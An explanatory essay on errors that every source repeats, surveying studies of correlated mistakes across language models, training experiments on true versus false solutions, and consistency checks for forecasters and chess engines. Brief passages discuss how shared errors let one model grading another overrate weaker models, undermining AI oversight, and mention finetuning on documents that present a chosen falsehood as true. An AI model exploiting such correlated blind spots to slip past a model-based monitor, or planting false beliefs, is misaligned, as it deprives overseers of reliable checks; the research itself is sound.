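# Catching errors that no source corrects, by consistency checks and first-principles derivation

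## Errors that every source repeats, and what an advisor can use against them

A large language model gets most of its information about the world from its corpus, the text its developers train it on. If the corpus contains both a false claim and its correction, the model has a chance of giving the right answer. A universal error is a false claim that every text on the subject repeats or assumes, so the corpus contains no correction for the model to learn.

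The difficulty grows when one AI system consults another. People and AI systems often check an answer by asking an advisor, a second AI system whose judgement they rely on. A research assistant might ask one whether a published constant is right. But the companies that build language models all draw heavily on the public internet, so the advisor was usually trained on the same texts as the system it advises. Where those texts are all wrong, the advisor will tend to confirm the mistake, and the confirmation will look like independent evidence.

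A minority-correct belief is a truth that some texts in the corpus state while most state the opposite. An advisor can find it by searching for the dissenting texts, or by giving more weight to the better source, such as a court's own ruling over a hundred blog posts about it. If the advisor is a model trained on these texts, the true answer is already in its training data. None of this helps with a universal error, because no source contradicts it, so only reasoning or a new observation can expose it.

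### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' errors overlap on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Overall agreement would be a poor measure, since two good models agree whenever both are right.

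| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both err | Expected from random picks | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard 2 (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer or a base architecture was each associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the regression controlled for these similarities. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement in error, with a further increase when both models were accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) independently found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that also includes the probability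 a model gives to each option.

Shared errors directly harm people who rely on an advisor. When Kim and colleagues used one model instead of the answer key to grade the others, it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. As a result, it overrated the models weaker than itself.

Nobody has settled why better models agree more when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models tend to pick these. Faulty answer keys would have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, two models that choose the right answer are both marked wrong and appear to share an error. The fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its recorded errors that comes from faulty keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck 152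 cases that three physics benchmarks had counted as failures by an OpenAI model. In 148 of them, the question, the key or the automatic grader was at fault. Many of those were errors in grading free-form answers, a problem multiple choice mostly avoids, so the share of recorded failures that are not the model's fault is probably much lower on the leaderboards.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard for everyone. When they reanalysed the leaderboard data with an estimate of each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement vanished, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But the difficulty estimate comes from the models' own answers. The excess shrank to noise when the data included only OpenAI's models, and returned as they added models from other companies.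 This matters for universal errors because a question that every text and every model gets wrong looks, in such data, exactly like a very hard question.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models failed together more often than chance, even after adjusting for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other 36 models, though this adjustment does not fully account for difficulty. They also measured the similarity of the models' free-form writing, using a compression program to detect shared structure. The excess over chance was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Choosing dissimilar advisors therefore probably reduces shared failures, but it does not make the advisors independent.

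Forecasting questions test for shared errors outside multiple choice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, but the average correlation hardly changed when Spiro excluded the 154 most likely to have done so.

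Those figures overstate how much error the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50%, with small unrelated variations, would both be off by about +0.5 on every question that resolves "no" and about −0.5 on every question that resolves "yes". Their errors would correlate almost perfectly even though they shared no beliefs. The direction of the errors is better evidence of sharing, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

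Asking the same model again does little to correct its errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, collected 2.51 million rough estimates of quantities from 15 open-weight models. Combining thirty answers from one model cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the errors had been able to cancel out. Debate between copies of a model brought their answers closer together but did not reduce their shared error. Treating a model's agreement with itself as confidence can also mislead. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers to a graduate-level science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

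For many of these shared mistakes, at least one source still has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers will be luck, because fifteen models were choosing from a short list of options. Still, the pattern is much closer to minority-correct belief, where the models with the right answer are outvoted, than to universal error. Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model in a panel gives the same wrong one. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) calls the share of such questions the shared-error floor.

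### What shared text explains

The obvious explanation for errors shared by models from different companies is that the models were trained on the same texts. Spiro found some weak evidence for this by comparing the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of Metaculus's human forecasters before ChatGPT came out. The two correlated at 0.87, as would make sense if the models had learned their biases from human writing, but the correlation rests on only five points and just misses the usual threshold of significance. Spiro also names similar fine-tuning on human ratings and similar architecture as possible causes, and did not test the three explanations against each other.

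Some shared errors do not come from a false statement in any text. All 15 of the models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. This looks like an estimation bias, and people show a similar one. Ding found that part of the models' apparent confidence on multiple-choice questions came from an option's position in the list.

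Even with the tilt in magnitudes removed, the errors of different models in the estimation study still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič decline to name the cause, which could be shared text or quirks of the questions. They checked the answer key and found too few suspect entries for it to be the main source. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence. The correlations do not show how many of the common mistakes are universal errors, and a benchmark could hardly show this, because whoever wrote its answer key needed a source for the right answers, and a universal error is one that no source corrects.

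### Three kinds of universal error

An advisor that cannot look up a correction or make its own observations can still use two methods, consistency checks and first-principles derivation. A consistency check tests whether several answers can all be true together, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports that GPT-4 failed such a check by forecasting that a sports record would move back and forth over the years, although a record can only move in one direction.

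Rederivation means deriving a claim from more basic premises, without using the claim itself. For instance, an advisor that doubts a printed formula derives it from the definitions and compares the result with the printed version.

How far these methods reach depends on where the evidence against the error lies.

Some errors that every source repeats contradict something else in the corpus. Suppose every text says a certain reservoir has a capacity of 40 million cubic metres, a surface of 2 square kilometres and a greatest depth of 15 metres. A reservoir with that surface and depth could hold at most 30 million cubic metres, and only if its walls were vertical, so at least one of the figures is wrong. An advisor who thinks to compare them can find the contradiction with one multiplication, but this check doesn't show which figure is wrong.

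**A longer argument can refute some errors from premises in the corpus.** No two sentences visibly contradict each other, so somebody has to derive the contradiction from the premises. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, describes something close to this in a review of what the information scientist Don Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge. One of its forms is a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two or more published premises.

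Mathematics has the clearest cases, because there the definitions alone can be enough to check a claim. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. A set is a perfect difference set if, for some number v, the differences between its members, taken as remainders on division by v, produce every remainder from 1 to v − 1 exactly once. The set {1, 2, 4} does this for v = 7. Paul Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in a finite perfect difference set, and at one point offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof. He posed the problem in at least 16 papers between 1976 and 1997. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, showed that the conjecture is false, since no finite perfect difference set contains {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. ChatGPT wrote most of a formal proof of the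 result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof runs to thousands of lines. Rederivation can find errors of this sort, which a quick comparison of statements would almost certainly miss.

**Errors that only observation can reveal.** If the first surveyors of the reservoir had misread its depth, and every later writer had computed the capacity from their figure, the published numbers would pass a consistency check. An advisor that rederived the capacity from the area and the depth would get the published value, and this would make matters worse by seeming to confirm a false figure. This is a coherent error, a false claim that contradicts nothing else the advisor believes. To find it, someone has to measure the depth again.

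Whether an error shows up as a visible contradiction or takes a long argument to refute depends on the advisor's skill, since a chain of steps that is too hard for one model may be easy for its successor. Better reasoning cannot recover the true figure for the misread depth, because no argument from the texts leads to it.

### Corrections that everyone has overlooked

All of this assumes that somebody knows every source repeats the error. In practice, they know only that a search found no correction, and the search may have been poor. The first form of undiscovered public knowledge on Davies's list is a hidden refutation, which is already in print but which nobody has connected with the claim it refutes.

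Erdős's conjecture was such a case. While preparing their paper, Alexeev and Mixon learned that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample, the set {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4}, in 1947, almost three decades before Erdős first posed the question. Hall's paper had appeared in a famous journal, and a standard collection of unsolved problems cites it two sentences before stating the conjecture as open. Alexeev and Mixon had missed it in what they call a reasonably deep literature search, and no language model they tried could find it, even when told that it existed. They found it by accident while looking for support for a different conjecture.

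Systematic searches have found more. In October 2025 a website that collects Erdős's problems listed 685 of its 1,105 as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report finding published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a similar search of 700 problems listed as open. It settled only thirteen, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions appear to be new.

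An error that seems universal may therefore be one that a very small minority of sources gets right. The advisor can find it hard to tell these cases apart from memory, because a correction it met once in training and cannot recall is no more useful to it than one nobody wrote. Searching again takes little effort and is worth doing first. If the search fails, the advisor can still try rederivation, which does not depend on whether a correction exists. The counterexample that Alexeev and Mixon worked out would have refuted the conjecture just as well if Hall had never published.

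## Which falsehoods training filters out and which it keeps

Training shapes how an advisor answers questions on which its corpus disagrees, before the advisor runs any check. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or character of each text. They adjust it to give more probability to whatever comes next, and it scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If half the texts on a question give one answer and half give another, the best-scoring model assigns 50% to each, regardless of which is true.

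Real models only approximate these frequencies. They have limited capacity, and what they learn from one text affects how they predict others, so they could still favour correct answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each came with a correct and a false solution.

### Contradictory solutions to 5,000 problems

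The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with the working written out step by step. Each problem appears twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. In one version of the corpus, a program introduces random errors by replacing a step with a plausible miscalculation that varies from problem to problem. In the other, it applies a single false rule to every problem of the same type.

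For example, a correct solution of 3(2x + 5) − 4x expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. A random error might end with 2x + 11. A false rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket gives 6x + 5, ends with 2x + 5, and produces the same mistake in every other bracket. Krestnikov calls such a rule coherent, but "consistent rule" is a safer name, because a coherent error can also mean a falsehood that nothing contradicts, and the correct solutions in the same corpus contradict this rule.

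Krestnikov trained models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), four of each size with different random starting points. To see which solution a model favoured, Krestnikov listed every false solution that the program could have written for a problem, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + … + P(falseₙ))

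Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a false one, so a model that copies frequencies scores 0.5, no matter how many forms the error could have taken. A higher score means the model gives the correct solution a probability greater than its frequency.

### Why comparing two answers misleads

The usual test in this field is simpler and compares the correct solution with one false solution to see which one the model gives a higher probability. When an error can take several forms, this test is biased towards the correct solution, which can be more likely than a single false solution even if the false solutions are more likely in total.

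Suppose half the texts about a problem give the correct answer, and the rest give one of ten plausible wrong answers, which the model cannot predict. If the model copies these frequencies, it gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, although the wrong answers together are just as probable as the correct one. With N possible errors, each gets 0.5/N, so the correct answer is more probable than any single error whenever N is two or more. The share avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers.

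The two measures gave very different pictures of the same models:

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Consistent rule: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

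By the pairwise measure, every model strongly favours the truth over random errors. By the share, an advantage appears only at 86 million parameters, where the share is 9 points above neutral and the pairwise figure is 37 points above. In a second corpus, each text gave either a correct or a false solution, and the correct and false solutions were for different problems. The share at 86 million parameters was nearly the same, 59.4%, but the advantage had already appeared at 12 million.

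The very low shares of the smallest models do not mean that they favour falsehood, because small models also assign some probability to solutions that appear nowhere in their corpus, which lowers the correct solution's share. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A slight preference for the truth in the smaller models could therefore have gone unnoticed.

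The truth had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any size. The shares fell a little below 50% mainly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

### Two failed attempts to find the cause

Krestnikov designed the experiments around an idea about compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and a good compressor saves space by storing a rule once instead of every case. The correct solutions all follow from a few short rules, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one because no rule produces them. A consistent false rule takes about as little space as the true one. This would explain why models filter out random errors and keep consistent ones. Krestnikov ran two experiments to test whether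 compression was the cause, and neither supported it.

The first experiment gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With two rules, a compressor needs an extra bit per problem to record which one applies, so the false solutions take more space and the correct solution should become more likely. But its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% with one false rule to 47.8% with two. Its win rate on the pairwise test rose from 47.0% to 79.1% because the same amount of probability was split between two false answers. The first version of the paper used this experiment as its main evidence for compression, and Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim.

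The second experiment used one false rule, which added a number from a fixed table to the product of a multiplication. Krestnikov varied the table's length from 1 entry to 64. A longer table takes more space to store, so the truth should again gain. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew, when measured only against the false answer in the corpus. It fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every answer the table could have produced, because models that had not learned the table were spreading their probability over its entries. Compression might still be part of the explanation, but neither experiment detected it.

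The shortest table also produced the only exception to the finding about consistent rules. With a single entry, the false rule always adds the same number, so there is only one false answer and no splitting. Yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, with solutions of almost equal length. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but notes that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the other steps correct. The rule may therefore fit the rest of the corpus less well than one that changes every case.

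Another result is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Krestnikov added checks against other areas of mathematics to the problems with a consistent false rule, and the correct solution then won 60.5% to 70.9% of pairs, up from about half. If the share confirmed this, it would mean that links between topics help training filter out a consistent falsehood. But Krestnikov measured only pairs, so splitting could account for some or all of the rise.

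### Errors that a model can predict

A third experiment avoided the splitting problem by scoring the correct answer against the same set of possible false answers in almost every condition. The corpora differed in how Krestnikov chose the false answer to include. In one corpus, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add, so a model could learn to predict the false answer from the problem. The models were larger, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and Krestnikov tested them on problems they had not seen in training.

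| How the corpus picked the false answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three last digits (418 and 474 million parameters only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one last digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one consistent false rule, scored against its single false answer | 49.3–50.7% |

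The correct answer's share shrank as it became easier to predict which false answer would appear. This pattern held for models up to the largest one tested.

Predictable errors may not have made the models favour falsehood. In the 474-million-parameter model trained with the one-digit pick, the correct answer had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the digit selected. Its overall share was low because of the other false answers on the list, and the model may have been less sure of its arithmetic. The corpora also contained different problems, so one set may have been harder to learn from. Repeating the experiment with identical problems would help to settle this.

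The architecture may matter too. On unseen problems, a 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design gave the correct answer 51.2% against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a newer design of nearly the same size. All of these models are far smaller than the ones people use as advisors, and Krestnikov makes no claims about the larger ones.

### When false answers outnumber true ones

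So far, true and false solutions were equally common. Corpora in which most texts are wrong are a harder test. Krestnikov trained models of 86 million parameters on corpora with two or four random errors for every correct solution. A model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a share of 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of errors per correct solution.

| Correct to false solutions | Share if the model copies frequencies | Measured share | Excess | Excess among solutions of equal length |
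|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 6.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 11.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 1 to 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 points | 11.4 points |

The advantage of the truth did not shrink as errors became more common. It may have grown, but this is less clear because part of the increase disappears when the solutions have equal length, and each ratio had only two training runs.

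When the false solutions all followed one consistent rule, the models favored the majority answer. A 3.5-million-parameter model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These figures come only from the pairwise test, but splitting does not affect them because a consistent rule has only one false answer to compare. Training therefore gave the truth some protection as a minority view when the majority made scattered mistakes, but no visible protection when the majority all made the same mistake. Widely repeated myths are usually closer to the shared mistake, since people copy them from each other.

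Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. One altered version replaced each name with a random name of the same kind. The other made the same swap everywhere, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal parts of original and altered text were then tested on pairs of new paragraphs. They chose the original in 69.5–71.5% of pairs when the swaps were random and in 45.9–48.7% when the swaps were consistent.

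Only the second result, from the consistent swap, is informative. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, so the random swaps could produce an enormous number of false versions, and a model that merely copied frequencies would have preferred the original in nearly every comparison. The consistent swap allowed only one false version per paragraph, so the neutral score was 50%, and the models showed no preference for the original.

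Using the share on paragraphs with a single name added little. There were about 2,800 possible false names, and even an 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered text gave the correct name only 5.6% of the total. For the consistent swap, the average was 52.4%, close to neutral, but it came from only 25 paragraphs of matching length per run.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Splitting probability among several wrong answers distorts the pairwise test, but it can help when a model has to give a single answer. A model that always gives its most likely answer can be right even when the wrong answers together are more probable than the correct one. An earlier study of chess showed how far this effect can go.

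Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on human chess games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players below a chosen rating. The models saw the moves and results but not the ratings or the rules. When they nearly always played their most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms the best of the people it learned from.

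They also proved that plain imitation cannot beat the best player. A model that picks each move as often as the players did gets the average of their results, which cannot exceed the best of them. The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, it comes to pick only the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from.

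A vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. Suppose ten players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise each play a different bad move. The best move has 40% of the probability and each bad one has 6%, so at low temperature the model always plays the best move. If all ten make the same mistake instead, the bad move has 60%, so lowering the temperature makes the model play it every time and do worse than any of the players.

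Zhang and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety explains why their third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in its corpus varied less than those in the corpora of the two weaker groups. This fits the theory, but varied moves are only an indirect sign of varied mistakes, and the comparison covers only three corpora.

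The same effect appears when Krestnikov's models write out solutions, always choosing the most likely next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and models trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. The gap also appeared at 3.5 million parameters, where the share had shown no preference for the truth. So one model can give more correct answers than another because its false alternatives are scattered, even if it gives the truth no more probability.

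### What later work added

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated the majority vote as one of several ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

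Training filters out independent mistakes more easily than shared ones. Abreu and colleagues point out that people outside a field often share the same misconceptions about it. A model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know, because then the texts on any subject come mainly from people who understand it. In their simulation, models trained on enough such experts became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. However, the simulation seems to have drawn each expert's errors separately, so it is stronger evidence that specialists help than that they can overcome a misconception everyone else shares.

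The part of the study closest to a universal error used questions that no expert could answer alone. One expert might know who employs a person and another which city the employer is in, and the question would be which city the person's employer is in. The best model that answered directly got 37% of these right, against 20% for a simple shortcut based on how often names appear together. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact first raised this to over 60%. So a model can sometimes reach a conclusion that appears nowhere in its corpus. But the experts wrote no false facts in this part, so it did not test whether a model can reach the right conclusion when every text repeats a wrong one. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

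Voting cannot select the right answer when none of the votes contain it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 answers per question from each of three reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was often not among the 16. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Writing and running a program to work out the answer corrected more mistakes than it introduced, which suggests that a different method helps more than further votes.

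The same limit applies to datasets that people or programs assemble from published papers, the subject of *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026). If a digit is misread in one paper, the error can be detected because correct values in other papers outnumber it. But if papers repeat a wrong value from the work they cite, it can become the majority value, and then no purely statistical method can distinguish it from the correct one. Finding the error then requires either physical reasoning or a record of where each value came from.

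### When "true" means "frequent"

Training could also favour the truth because false statements tend to appear together. A text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed that this clustering is enough for a very small model to learn to separate true statements from false ones internally.

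Their corpus consisted of pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. If a fraction ρ of the pairs is correct, detecting which kind a pair is saves up to H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits when predicting the second fact. This maximum is 1 bit when half the pairs are correct, about 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all are. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is loose evidence that false statements cluster, because the label usually means that the article reports an event as not having happened.

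In this small model, the "true" answer is defined as the one that appears most often in the corpus. The model would therefore treat an error that every source repeats as true, and a correction, if given one, as false.

Large models also do not improve steadily at telling what is true from what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive saved versions of two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, which had trained on trillions of words and word fragments. They showed each version some obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it to judge surprising truths (such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there) and common misconceptions. The models' performance rose and fell abruptly during training, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Later training makes certain common misconceptions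 and conspiracy theories less frequent in models' answers, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), though people can only train against errors they know about.

### When no text has the correct answer

All of Krestnikov's corpora contain some correct solutions, and the chess records contain some best moves, so none of these experiments tested an error present in every source. A model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a share of 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of false solutions per correct one, and this share approaches zero as K grows. If the data contain no correct solutions, the share is zero, so there is no correct minority for training to favour and there are no correct answers for a low temperature to bring out.

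If a model still assigns the truth any probability, that probability has to come from what it learned elsewhere. When the errors in their corpus were random, Krestnikov's larger models gave the correct answer more than half the probability on problems they had never seen, because they had learned the rules from other problems. A model might therefore work out the right answer to a problem whose every published solution is wrong. But the unseen problems had no published solutions, right or wrong, so the models had no memorised wrong answer to overcome. A direct test would train a model on the correct rule everywhere except on a few problems, each of which always appears with the same false solution. Synthetic document finetuning comes closer to this test. It further trains a model on generated documents in which a chosen falsehood is always presented as true, although the model has often learned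 the truth beforehand.

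## How a consistency check finds a contradiction

Every consistency check depends on a rule that links the answers to several questions. Fluri and colleagues, who developed the method to find mistakes in models whose answers people cannot grade, write such a rule in two parts:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here P is a relation between questions, and Q is a relation between their true answers. Whenever the questions satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. If a model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong.

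One of their examples is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. A team has to survive the group stage to win, so its chance of surviving must be at least 50%. If the forecaster puts that chance at 40%, we know before the tournament that at least one of the two figures is wrong. As with the reservoir, the check does not show which one, and figures that pass it could still both be wrong.

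Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it when they don't know a program's correct output. A tester may not know the sine of 37°, but it has to equal the sine of 143°. If the program gives different values for the two angles, it has a bug.

The proof is only as reliable as the rule it uses. The rule about sines follows from a definition, but an advisor will often take its rules from the same corpus as the claims it is testing. If one of those rules is a universal error, true answers can break it and set off a false alarm.

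### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can't tell the right rating for a difficult position, but they know that some positions must have the same rating. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making that move can't change who is winning.

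| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

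Large conflicts were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% after the move it had recommended, because that move let White force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as far before answering reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Random sampling also missed many of the worst conflicts. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the biggest differences in rating. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, but the gain was entirely in the larger conflicts. Differences above 0.05 were less common in its sample than in a random one (8.9% against 15.0%).

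The second test used 380 questions about future events. It scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
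| Monotonicity | Forecasts of records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule. But the Bayes figures are not comparable with the others, because the Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two products. So a gap of 0.04 is enough for a strong violation, while the negation check requires a gap of 0.2.

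For the third test, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They also wrote ten altered versions of each record, changing the number of earlier crimes or the seriousness of the charge. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Unlike the chess rules, the rule here is a judgement about how bail should work, though few people would dispute it.

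They then tried to make the forecasts more consistent by prompting the model to write down the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The change on Bayes' rule amounts to only five of the 51 sets of questions. A model that passes one kind of check may therefore be no more consistent in general.

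### Measuring a contradiction by a sure profit

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each check, so scores from different checks cannot be added up or compared. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) replaced these formulas with a single measure, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, but only 40% when the question is worded differently. These figures can be treated as the prices of two tickets that each pay $1 if the event happens. A trader who buys the 40-cent ticket and sells the 70-cent one keeps 30 cents whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book.

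At fixed prices the trader could repeat these bets forever, and any contradiction would be worth an unlimited sum. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that prices move as the trader bets. Moving a price from p to q earns the trader ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it does not. A negative result is a loss. In this example, the trader does best by moving both prices to 55.5 cents:

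| Outcome | Moving 70 cents to 55.5 | Moving 40 cents to 55.5 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −23.21 cents | +32.75 cents | +9.54 cents |
| It does not happen | +39.43 cents | −29.89 cents | +9.54 cents |

The score for this contradiction is the guaranteed profit, about 9.5 cents. Consistent forecasts score zero.

The measure gives more weight to contradictions between probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, and another gives them 89% and 1%. Both totals are ten points from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is about 1 cent in the first case and 5.7 cents in the second. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is at least 1 cent. By that standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites.

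They compared this measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, for forecasters built on eight models. More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. The correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. It varied widely between checks. On the same two sets, it was 0.92 and 0.71 for a check on conditional probabilities, and 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation check.

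Stronger models tend to be better at both tasks, which explains part of the correlation. For comparison, models' error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues also tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than answering 50% every time.

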